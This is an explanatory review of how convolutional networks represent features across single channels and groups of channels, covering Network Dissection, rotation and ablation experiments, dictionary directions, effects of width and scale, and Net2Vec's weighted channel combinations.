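# Features carried by groups of neurons in convolutional networks, and the limits of explaining them from one example

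## Neurons, channels and positions in a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns to process images mainly by training on examples. It takes an image as a grid of pixel values, passes it through a series of layers, and produces an output such as a label for the main object in the picture. The layers between the input and the output, called hidden layers, compute numbers that track edges, textures, parts of objects and sometimes whole objects. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent.

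Interpreting a convolutional network usually starts with finding out what one of its detectors responds to. This works surprisingly often. But a network can also represent a feature, meaning some property of the image, across several detectors, so that no single detector captures all of it. Methods for interpreting these combinations often rely on only one photograph, one synthetic picture, or the few images that produced the strongest response. An interpretation that fits those images may fail on other instances of the feature. Seeing where this happens requires knowing how a layer's numbers are arranged.

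### How an image becomes a block of numbers

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is already a block of numbers: 224 high, 224 wide and 3 deep, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns one block into another. It contains a set of small filters, each a grid of weights. The network lays a filter over a patch of the incoming block, multiplies every number in the patch by the matching weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. Then it moves the filter along and does the same again. For a filter that moves one step at a time, the value of detector z at position (x, y) is

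a[x, y, z] = max(0, b_z + Σ w_z[i, j, c] · p[x+i, y+j, c])

where p is the incoming block, w_z holds the filter's weights, b_z is the constant, and the sum runs over the patch (i, j) and the full depth c. The weights do not depend on x or y, so the same detector runs everywhere in the image. Its results fill one flat sheet, and the sheets of all the detectors, laid one behind another, make up the new block. A channel is one such detector applied at every position.

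InceptionV1 is a good example. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* and entered it as GoogLeNet in that year's ImageNet competition, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. The grid gets coarser and the number of channels grows through the network, from 112×112×64 after the first layer to 28×28×256 a few layers later and 7×7×1024 near the end. The layer that interpretability papers call mixed4d is about two thirds of the way through and outputs a 14×14×528 block for each image, or 103,488 numbers. Its 528 channels come from four parallel branches: 112 from 1×1 filters, 288 from 3×3 filters, 64 from 5×5 filters, and 64 from a branch that first takes local maxima.

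In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) picture such a block as a cube and cut it in three ways. The smallest piece is a neuron, which is one channel at one position, and mixed4d has 103,488 of them. A cut along one channel gives a 14×14 sheet, a coarse map of where in the image that channel responded. A cut at one position gives the activation vector, the list of all 528 channel values at that position.

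Grouping neurons by channel or by position loses information. Suppose a photograph shows a Labrador and one channel responds to floppy ears. The sum of that channel's activations across all positions measures how strongly the network detected floppy ears, but not where. The vector at the ear's position keeps the location, but mixes the ear's contribution with those of fur, background and anything else the network detected there. Single neurons keep both kinds of information, but nobody can look through a hundred thousand of them.

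The literature is loose with these words. Many papers say "neuron" when they mean a whole channel, and others say "unit" or "filter".

How far one can trust the examples also depends on the network. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues chose InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though they did not know why. Results from it probably make any method that interprets channels one at a time look better than it would on other networks.

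### Receptive fields

A neuron in mixed4d has an address on a 14×14 grid, and neighbouring addresses lie 16 pixels apart in the image. It would be natural to assume that each neuron covers its own 16-pixel square. In fact it draws on far more. Its receptive field is the region of the image whose pixels can affect its value, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for the width of that region:

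r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

Here k_l is the filter width in layer l, and each s is the stride of an earlier layer, meaning how many positions its filter moves at a time. InceptionV1's first filter is 7 pixels wide and moves 2 pixels at a time. The next layer takes the maximum over windows 3 positions wide, which adds (3 − 1) × 2 = 4 pixels and brings the total to 11. Each later layer adds more, because each of its steps covers more pixels of the image. Along the widest path, the total is 59 pixels at the first Inception module, 91 at the second and 363 at mixed4d. The image is 224 pixels across, so a mixed4d neuron near the middle of the grid can in principle depend on every pixel.

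A neuron depends much more on the central pixels of its receptive field than on the outer ones. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the neuron's value with respect to that pixel. Central pixels have more influence because they reach the neuron by many routes through the layers, while outer pixels have very few. In a simple stack of identical filters two pixels wide, the number of routes follows the binomial coefficients, which approach a bell curve as layers are added. With n layers, the width of that curve grows as √n while the theoretical receptive field grows as n, so the most influential pixels occupy a shrinking fraction of the field. In their simulations, the fitted exponents were 0.56 for the width and −0.43 for the fraction, close to the predicted 0.5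 and −0.5.

The proof covers simplified networks, and the field tends to widen during training. The proof also concerns influence averaged over inputs, so a distant object may still matter in a particular photograph. For example, the vector over the Labrador's ear may also depend on the grass behind the dog. Treating the activation vector at a position as a description of the image around it is therefore only a fair approximation.

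### Three tools for studying a single channel

The oldest way to study a channel is to look at the real images that activate it. A researcher runs a large collection of photographs through the network, sorts them by how strongly the channel responds, and looks at the top of the list, usually with the responsible patch marked. If the first fifteen photographs all show bicycle wheels, it is reasonable to guess that the channel responds to wheels. Images further down the list show what produces a moderate response. But photographs can't separate what causes the response from what often appears with it. If the top images all contain both wheels and roads, a researcher can't tell which one the channel responds to.

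Feature visualization avoids this problem by building an image from scratch. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts from random noise, computes how the channel's activation would change if each pixel got slightly brighter or darker, adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. This is gradient ascent on the image, with the network's weights fixed. The target can be one neuron or the channel's whole sheet, and most of the paper's pictures use the sheet. Without constraints, the procedure produces high-frequency static that activates the channel strongly but resembles nothing in the world. The paper therefore adds constraints, for instance by shifting, rotating or rescaling the image a little at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the channel after these changes can build up. Whatever appears in the final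 picture is there because it raised the activation, which can't be assumed of what appears in a photograph. However, an ordinary run produces only one, extreme picture.

With both tools, a person still has to name what they see, which doesn't scale to networks with thousands of channels. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) automated the naming in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They merged several labelled image collections into one dataset, Broden, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to object parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark exactly which pixels belong to the concept. The procedure for one channel is as follows.

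1. Run every Broden image through the network and find the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
2. Enlarge the channel's coarse sheet to the size of the label map by interpolation, and mark the pixels at or above that level. This gives a mask for each image.
3. Compare the masks with the labelled regions of each concept, using intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by the area they cover together.
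4. Count the channel as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, and where several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest score.

Suppose the channel's mask covers 20 pixels, the label "dog" covers 30, and they share 10. The union is 20 + 30 − 10 = 40 pixels, and the IoU is 10/40 = 0.25. Network Dissection adds up the overlaps and the unions over all the relevant images before it divides, so a large overlap in one image is not enough to give a channel a good score. If a second image has a 5-pixel mask and a 15-pixel dog that do not overlap, the score over both images is 10/(40 + 20), or about 0.17.

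A cut-off of 0.04 is somewhat lenient, but less so than it looks, because the threshold in the first step keeps the masks small and so limits the scores. If a colour fills a tenth of all the pixels in the dataset and the mask fills 0.5%, the IoU cannot go much above 0.05 even when every masked pixel has the right colour. Zhou and colleagues single out bus and airplane detectors with an IoU above 0.25 as good. They also found that moving the cut-off changes the number of detectors in each network but hardly changes the ranking of the networks.

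Zhou and colleagues tested Network Dissection's labels against human-written phrases by asking crowd workers whether a given phrase described most of a channel's top patches, without telling them where the phrase came from. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, 91% of the votes on human-written phrases were positive, against 71% for Network Dissection's labels. In the first layer the figures were 82% and 37%. Some of the gap comes from vocabulary, since the method can only use labels that exist in Broden. For example, raters wrote "horizontal lines" for a channel that the algorithm labelled "crosswalk". Keeping only the top label also hides some of what a channel responds to. One channel in a GoogLeNet trained to recognise scenes responded to both white ellipsoids and jets, and a single word would have described at most one of them.

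### When channels and features do not match up

A channel that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. The standard example is channel 55 of mixed4e, the layer after mixed4d. This channel responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) considered whether it responds to some subtle property common to cats and cars. They concluded that it doesn't, because the images synthesised for the channel contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each recognisable on its own. A high value in this channel is therefore not enough to determine which of these features is in the picture.

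Several channels can also carry one feature together, which is called a distributed code. In mixed4c, the layer before mixed4d, Olah and colleagues found a channel that responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The weights into mixed4d spread this car feature over a number of channels that mostly respond to dogs, although the researchers had expected another car channel there. Finding the car feature in mixed4d therefore requires looking for a direction, meaning a weighted combination of channels. Individually, those channels look like dog detectors that also respond to cars.

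An instance is one occurrence of a feature in one image, such as a particular Labrador's left ear in one photograph. A facet is one of several visibly different kinds of input that activate the same channel or direction. For example, channel 9 of mixed5a, a later layer of InceptionV1, responds to balls, and *Feature Visualization* shows several types with quite different surfaces. Each type is a facet, and different photographs of the same type contain different instances of that facet.

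A channel can have many facets without being polysemantic. The ball channel responds to a single concept that varies in appearance, while a channel that responds to both cats and cars is polysemantic because the two are unrelated. A single optimised picture may not reveal the difference, because it can show just one ball or one cat.

### Which unit, and how many examples

Anyone interpreting a layer's activations must therefore choose a unit to interpret and how many examples to use. The unit can be a neuron, a channel, the vector at a position, a direction, or some group of these. The examples can range from a single photograph or synthesised picture to an entire dataset. The two choices are easy to confuse because papers that move from single channels to combinations often change the number of examples at the same time.

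The choice of unit to study is independent of the number of images used. A researcher could study one channel of mixed4d across ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs, from its weakest responses to its strongest. The study could describe that channel correctly on every image and still miss the car feature, if the channel carries only a small share of it. Another researcher could take one photograph of a Labrador and interpret the full 528-number vector over its ear, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* does for every position in an image. That vector includes whatever the channels carry jointly at that position, but one photograph isn't enough to separate what holds for floppy ears in general from what holds only for this dog on this lawn.

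## Whether the single neuron is the natural unit

Most work on interpreting convolutional networks takes the channel as its unit, for the practical reason that channels come with the network and don't have to be searched for. But researchers have disagreed since at least 2013 about whether a channel is more meaningful than any other weighted combination of its layer's values.

A layer with two channels shows what the disagreement is about. Such a layer turns each position of an image into a point on a plane, with one channel's value along the horizontal axis and the other's along the vertical axis. Reading a channel means measuring how far the point lies along that channel's axis. One can also measure along any other line through the origin. For a direction v, written as a list of weights, the reading is

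⟨φ(x), v⟩ = v_1·φ_1(x) + v_2·φ_2(x) + …

where φ(x) is the activation vector for image x. Suppose the two channels have the values 3 and 1. The direction (0.71, 0.71) then gives a reading of about 2.8, and (0.71, −0.71) gives about 1.4. Anyone who has those two readings can work out the original 3 and 1, so turning the axes loses no information.

The channel axes may still be special, because the network replaces negative values with zero separately in each channel. Rotating the axes before this step changes the result, so training could favour features that line up with channels. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

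Some of the experiments use fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the values from the previous layer. These layers have no positions, so a neuron and a channel are the same thing there. The papers use "unit" for both.

### Images picked by random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single units with random directions. From a set of images the network had not trained on, they picked those that most activated a given unit. They then picked the images whose activation vectors φ(x) had the largest inner product with a random direction v. They did this with a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then with AlexNet on ImageNet photographs.

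The two kinds of direction produced rows of images that looked about equally coherent. For example, one MNIST unit picked out digits with a diagonal straight stroke, and one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

The test does show that similar top images are weak evidence that a channel is special, since a random mixture of channels can produce them too. For example, if a channel's top fifteen images all show bicycle wheels, that doesn't prove the channel is dedicated to wheels.

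It is much weaker evidence that channels are no better than random directions. The researchers judged the rows by eye and didn't count how many directions looked coherent. Their descriptions were also generous. They described one unit as responding to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", which fits many handwritten digits, and several of the MNIST rows consist almost entirely of twos. Similar images also tend to have similar activation vectors, so the images furthest out along almost any direction will probably resemble one another. Finally, the test covers only the extreme end of each direction. Szegedy and colleagues noted that this kind of analysis doesn't explain what the network does with the rest of its inputs.

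### Turning the axes of a whole layer

Network Dissection scores a channel against labelled regions across a whole dataset, so it can replace judging channels by eye. Zhou and colleagues used it to test two hypotheses by rotating a layer's axes. If most directions in the layer are interpretable, the rotation should change which concepts are detected but not how many. If training has aligned concepts with individual channels, the rotation should make many of the detectors disappear.

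Researchers tested the last convolutional layer, with 256 channels, of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They multiplied every activation vector by a random rotation, a 256×256 matrix that turns all the axes together and keeps them at right angles. Then they scored the 256 new axes as if they were channels and counted the distinct concepts that had at least one detector. The rotated layer had 80% fewer of these concepts than the original. With partial rotations, the count fell further the more they turned the axes. Ten repeats of the full rotation, on networks trained on ImageNet and on another set of scene photographs, also produced clear drops.

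The rotation does not reduce accuracy, because the next layer can undo it. If f(x) is the original activation vector, r = Qf(x) is the rotated one and g is the rest of the network, then g(Qᵀr) is exactly the original output. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn from rotated activations. They froze the lower layers, then reset and retrained the top three. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one. Rotating a layer can therefore make its individual axes much harder to interpret while leaving the layer just as useful for classification.

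The experiment also shows how the random-direction test could mislead someone who sees only the top images. For the concept "head", the top images for one of the rotated axes looked highly consistent, but across the full dataset that axis overlapped less with labelled heads than the best single channel did.

Besides the gaps in Broden's vocabulary, an important limit is that the experiment used only random rotations. A random rotation mixes all 256 channels into every new axis, with a typical weight of about 1/16 on each. The experiment therefore shows that channels beat arbitrary mixtures, but it provides little evidence about how they would compare with carefully chosen ones.

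How well concepts line up with channels also depends on how the network was trained. Adding batch normalization, which rescales each channel's values to a common average and spread during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors, though accuracy rose slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%. Zhou and colleagues suspect rescaling lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns. If so, an accurate network can end up with rather uninformative channels.

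### What happens when a channel is removed

A channel might match a concept well and still contribute little to the network's answers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation, which here means fixing all of a unit's values at zero and measuring how much worse the network gets. They wanted to know whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. Their selectivity index for a unit is

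selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit that responds only to dogs scores 1.

More selective units were not consistently more important, as measured by how much removing them hurt a network's performance. In a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

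Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and removed growing numbers of channels from each. The five networks that did best on new images withstood this better than the five that did worst. They took this to suggest that networks which generalise well depend less on individual units. Their selectivity index gives a low score to a unit that carries a little information about every class, so they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which counts that information, and got similar results. They didn't test selectivity for features smaller than a class, such as wheels or fur.

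Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by measuring accuracy on each class separately. One channel in the last convolutional layer of their AlexNet, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place, responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in that layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

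The two papers could disagree because overall accuracy is a poor way to detect a channel that matters for only a few classes. When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the drops in the individual classes. A loss of 50 points in one class out of 365 therefore lowers overall accuracy by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. Small gains in other classes, which also occurred, can offset part of that drop.

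The same arithmetic helps explain why the selective channels seemed less important. A channel that responds only to waterfalls can have little effect on accuracy for the other 364 classes, while one that carries a little information about many classes can affect all of them. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing the more selective channels from their AlexNet tended to cause smaller drops in overall accuracy, though it tended to cause larger drops in the worst-affected class.

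Zhou and colleagues ran a control that largely addresses the objection that picking the worst of 365 noisy class accuracies will always turn up some damage. The accuracies are noisy because the scene dataset has 200 test images per class and ImageNet has only 50. In the control, they rotated the layer at random, removed one of the new axes, rotated back, and looked for the worst-hit class in the same way. Removing real channels did clearly more damage to individual classes than removing random directions, both in AlexNet and in an 18-layer residual network. The difference in overall accuracy was tiny.

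They also tested whether a channel's concept scores could predict which class it mattered to most. They trained a simple classifier on the channels of three AlexNets and tested it on the channels of two others that had started from different random weights. It predicted the correct class for 38.67% of the channels, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. The labels from Network Dissection evidently contain some information about what a channel does for the network, although most of the predictions were wrong.

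For each class, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the remaining channel whose loss most reduced accuracy on that class. Accuracy fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of randomly chosen channels had almost no effect. So a class depends on particular channels, but usually on quite a few of them.

Training can change how much recognizing a class depends on any single channel. Zhou and colleagues used dropout, randomly switching off half of the layer's channels in each training batch. No single channel then mattered as much to any class. The layer also had far fewer interpretable channels, and accuracy was 2% lower.

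*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that if two channels carry the same information, removing either one may do no harm, so ablation will make both look unimportant. Ablation also applies only to a network that has finished training, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a penalty on class selectivity to the training objective. They found that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that learning it sometimes makes them worse, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports.

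That is a serious point against treating selective channels as essential, but the bedroom result still holds, because a network can use a bed channel heavily even if a different network could work without one. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) defends studying single units on similar grounds, as a way to see which visual concepts a trained classifier uses for each kind of scene. It also concedes that the approach relies on interpretable units emerging during training.

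### Axes chosen to fit the data

The rotation experiment compared channels with random mixtures. A harder test is to compare the channels with directions fitted to the network's activations.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, did this for AlexNet with principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The components are also a rotated set of axes, but the data determine the rotation.

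Dey and colleagues call an explanation complete if it accurately reflects what the network does. The simpler of their two measures of completeness was the share of the activations' variance that a set of directions accounts for. In the first fully connected layer, they needed 42 principal components to cover 80% of the variance, compared with the 2,782 highest-variance neurons. Neurons could not have done better than principal components, which are by definition the axes that capture the most variance in the fewest directions. But the gap would have been much smaller if the neurons had varied independently of one another, so many of them must vary together.

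Their other measure was ablation, which doesn't favour principal components by construction. They removed directions in order of variance and recorded AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, accuracy fell faster when they removed the top components than when they removed the top neurons.

They then asked 22 people to look at pictures arranged along each direction. Each person saw the pictures in the correct order and in a shuffled order, and had to pick the version that changed coherently from left to right. Participants did better with principal components, on average, in every layer. The difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. This is a modest test, since a person can notice a gradual change without being able to say what feature is changing. But it covers points along the whole direction, whereas most studies show people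 only the strongest examples.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran a much larger comparison, with 481 participants and two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. They used a dictionary, meaning a set of directions fitted to many activation vectors so that a weighted sum of the directions approximates each vector. They sampled 80 channels, which they call neurons, from each network and found a matching direction for each channel.

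1. Take the 300 photographs that activate the channel most.
2. Fit a dictionary of ten directions to the activations of the channel's whole layer on those photographs.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest of the ten.

In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated the channel or direction, nine contrasting images, and two new images between the two sets. The participant had to say which new image belonged with the strongly activating ones, so a guess would be right half the time. In the first experiment, on ResNet50, participants got 78.8% right for channels and 83.5% for dictionary directions.

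Colin and colleagues noticed that participants could get some trials right without working out the pattern. If all the contrasting images show monkeys, for example, a participant can pick the image without a monkey. The researchers therefore reran the experiment with contrasting images from the same or related categories. The scores were 76.2% for channels and 85.1% for dictionary directions, which widened the gap from 4.7 to 8.9 points. On VGG16, with the same change, they were 77.1% and 81.5%. After looking through the trials, the researchers thought the change had only partly fixed the problem.

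The dictionary directions scored better in deeper layers, while the channels did not reliably improve. The directions also affected the networks' outputs at least as much as the matching channels did, judging by how sensitive the outputs were to small changes in each. So the directions' advantage doesn't come from patterns that are easy to see but have little effect on the output.

The choice of unit even affected which network looked more interpretable. With channels, ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equal. With dictionary directions, ResNet50 came out ahead. Colin and colleagues trace this to how widely each network spreads its patterns across channels, which they measured with a score that is 1 for a direction made of a single channel and 0 for one spread evenly over the whole layer. For a direction d over p channels, the score is

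H = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights, none of which is negative here, and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. For scale, in a layer of 100 channels, a direction spread evenly over 41 of them would score 0.40. Judging ResNet50 by its channels therefore undersells it somewhat more than it does VGG16.

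Channels are still somewhat useful, since people identified the right image from a channel's top examples about three times in four, well above chance. The comparison slightly favors the dictionary, because the photographs used to fit a direction could reappear among its test images. Both sides of the comparison use strongly activating images, so it gives no information about moderate responses.

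A fitted direction may have one effect when it is weak and another when it is strong. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that making an activation vector longer without changing its direction can switch neurons in later layers on or off. Even a clear name for a direction therefore may not fully describe what the network does with it.

The experiments contradict each other less than the papers' titles suggest. Channels align with human concepts much better than random directions do, and removing one channel can ruin the network's recognition of a particular class. But directions fitted to the data align better still, and a class usually relies on a group of channels. A channel can therefore be partly meaningful and still be an incomplete unit. For example, a channel may respond to beds while the network stores much of its information about beds elsewhere.

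### Wider and larger networks

How much we can learn from a single neuron also depends on how many neurons its layer has. In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) trained pairs of convolutional networks that differed in width. On MNIST, the next-to-last layer had either 20 or 2,048 neurons, and both networks reached 99.0% accuracy. They then synthesised images for individual neurons and, using activation atlases, for directions obtained by averaging similar activation vectors from many inputs.

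In the narrow network, the images for single neurons looked about as much like digits as those for the averaged directions. In the wide network, only the images for the directions were still interpretable. Those directions also separated variants that the narrow network had merged, such as fours with a closed top and sevens with a bar across them. The CIFAR-10 networks had widths of 64 and 2,048 and accuracies of 83% and 82%. The wide one separated cars by colour and horses by the way they faced, but its individual neurons were again harder to interpret.

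Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained networks to sort photographs into three broad categories, then froze every layer except the last, which they retrained to distinguish finer classes within those categories. Wider networks did better on the finer task, although width had made almost no difference on the original one. So the wide layers held more information than the narrow ones, in a form that wasn't visible in single neurons.

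Network Dissection reports a result that seems to conflict with this. When Zhou and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 channels, they found many more distinct concept detectors, with about the same accuracy. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added little. The two studies may not really conflict, because they differ in almost everything, including the layer, the images and the measure of interpretability. A wider layer could also contain more clean detectors in total while they make up a smaller share of its neurons. Gilboa and Gur-Ari visualised randomly selected neurons, so they could easily have missed a small group of clean ones.

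Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found this kind of pattern in much larger models. They studied "Rosetta Neurons", which recur in separately trained models. They ran the same inputs through two models and kept the pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match by activation correlation. In vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta Neurons grew as a power of the total neuron count, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At those rates, a model with ten times as many neurons has three to five times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share falls to between a third and a half of what it was. Untrained models produced very few matches and no such trend.

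In one test, GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, judged whether each neuron's 20 most activating images showed a single coherent feature. In OpenCLIP, a family of image models, the share of Rosetta Neurons judged coherent rose with model size, while the share of other neurons judged coherent fell. Larger models thus seem to have more neurons worth interpreting individually, but the majority that are not worth interpreting this way seems to grow faster.

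Dravid and colleagues explain this with superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. They rank features by usefulness and assume that the usefulness of the feature at rank r falls off as r^(−β), with β greater than 1. They write s_r for how cleanly some single neuron isolates that feature. Isolating a feature brings diminishing returns, and the total budget for it grows in proportion to the number of neurons N. The best use of the budget then maximises

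Σ r^(−β) · log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The solution is s_r = (r_0/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cut-off r_0, and zero for all the others. Adding up these amounts uses a budget roughly proportional to r_0^β, so the cut-off grows as N^(1/β), which is slower than N. As it moves outward, the top features become cleaner and a few more join them, while the long tail stays mixed. An exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 would correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

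The model fits the trend well, but it assumes the power law for usefulness rather than deriving it from how networks train. The neurons in the study belong to transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, so applying the same curve to convolutional channels is a guess. A neuron that passed the test on its 20 strongest images may still respond to something else at lower activations.

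## How many channels one concept needs

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tried to count how many channels a network needs for each concept in Broden, the labelled image collection used in Network Dissection. They first argued that a network must express at least some concepts through combinations of channels, because a layer usually has far fewer channels than the number of concepts the network may need for a complicated scene. For example, the last convolutional layer of their AlexNet has 256 channels, while Broden has 1,197 concepts.

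The argument makes combinations of channels likely in general, but it doesn't establish how AlexNet represents any particular concept. AlexNet may not represent every concept in Broden. It could have a dedicated channel for dogs and no representation of ashcans, so researchers have to measure each concept separately.

### From one channel to a weighted sum

Net2Vec extends Network Dissection from single channels to weighted sums of channels. For one concept, the procedure is as follows.

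1. Run Broden's 60,000 or so images through the network and set a threshold T_k for each channel k at its top 0.5% of activations, as in Network Dissection.
2. Turn each channel's sheet into a map of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the activation is above T_k.
3. Multiply each map by a weight w_k, add up the results, and pass the sum through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
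4. Adjust the weights on a set of training images until the output matches the labelled pixels as closely as possible.
5. Mark every pixel where the output is above ½, and compute the IoU over a separate set of images, again as in Network Dissection.

The third step gives the predicted mask

M(x; w) = σ( Σ_k w_k · [A_k(x) > T_k] )

where A_k(x) is channel k's sheet for image x, and the bracket is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. Net2Vec enlarges the maps to the size of the labels only after this thresholding, whereas Network Dissection enlarges the sheets first. Suppose three channels have the weights 2, 1 and −3. Where the first two are above their thresholds, the sum is 3 and the output is 0.95, so the pixel belongs to the mask. Where the first and third are above theirs, the sum is −1 and the output is 0.27, so it doesn't. A negative weight can therefore remove false alarms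 that a single channel would leave in.

A single channel is the special case in which the weights form a one-hot vector, with one weight equal to 1 and the rest 0. The output is then σ(1), about 0.73, where the channel is above its threshold, and σ(0), exactly 0.5, everywhere else. Keeping only values above ½ returns the channel's own mask. The comparison between one channel and many is reasonably fair because both use the same thresholds and scoring. Fong and Vedaldi also picked the best single channel on the training images and scored it on the separate ones.

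Small concepts need some care in the fourth step. If a concept fills a tenth of the average image, a blank mask is already right for 90% of the pixels. The training objective corrects for this by weighting the two kinds of error:

loss per pixel = −[ α · L · log M + (1 − α) · (1 − L) · log(1 − M) ]

Here L is 1 on the concept's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and α is 1 minus the average fraction of the image that the concept fills. In the example, α is 0.9, so a concept pixel counts nine times as much as a background pixel.

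Only 682 concepts have labels that work for this segmentation task. Fong and Vedaldi therefore added a classification task for 1,189 concepts, in which the fitted vector is used to predict whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. They averaged each channel's activations over all positions, without thresholds, and fitted one weight per channel plus a constant. They trained on equal numbers of images with and without the concept.

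Unlike the other task, the segmentation task uses only images that contain the concept. To score well, a vector for dogs has to separate dogs from lawns and sofas, but marking cats in pictures without dogs doesn't lower its score. A good segmentation score is therefore evidence that the vector finds dogs in dog pictures, but much weaker evidence that it distinguishes dogs from other animals.

### What the combinations gain

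Weighted combinations of channels did better on average than the best single channel in every layer of AlexNet, and usually for individual concepts too. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well on the held-out images.

| AlexNet layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
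| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Combinations of channels did up to four times as well as single channels, even for plain colours. In *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, Fong and Vedaldi report improvements of up to 0.4 in IoU and 50 percentage points in classification accuracy. On many images, the best single channel marks nothing because it never reaches its activation threshold.

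When a combination of channels does worse than a single channel on new images, the most likely cause is the fitting, because a combination includes every single channel as a special case. The pattern in the segmentation column therefore probably doesn't mean that deeper layers rely more on single channels. Fong and Vedaldi found that the failures involved two kinds of concept. Some had very few training images, mostly between 10 and 100, which 256 weights can easily overfit. Others filled less than 1% of the image on average, which is fewer than two positions on conv5's 13 by 13 grid.

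Other results fit this explanation. Classification, which doesn't depend on fine spatial detail, shows no decline with depth in its column. Its failures in conv5 came almost entirely from a shortage of examples. Of 133 concepts, 103 had at most 20 positive training images. Grid size also affected the comparison between networks. GoogLeNet's last module, which has a 7×7 grid, segmented concepts worse than VGG16's last convolutional layer, which has a 14×14 grid. An earlier GoogLeNet module with a 14×14 grid did better than VGG16.

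To estimate how many channels a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest weights, refitted the weights, and measured the score as they added more channels back. In conv5, segmentation scores peaked at about 8 channels for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Classification scores levelled off by 50 channels for most categories, and scores for scenes were close to their best with about 15.

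These numbers are rough guides, because the experiments tested only certain sizes, doubling at each step over most of the segmentation range, and the averages combine very different curves. Scores for airplanes and sofas kept improving as channels were added. Those for birds and cows peaked early and then fell slightly, while those for bottles and chairs fell as soon as a second channel was added. Adding channels can't remove information about a concept, so a peak at 8 may only mean that there were too few images to fit more than eight weights. The task also matters, since colours needed the most channels of any category in segmentation.

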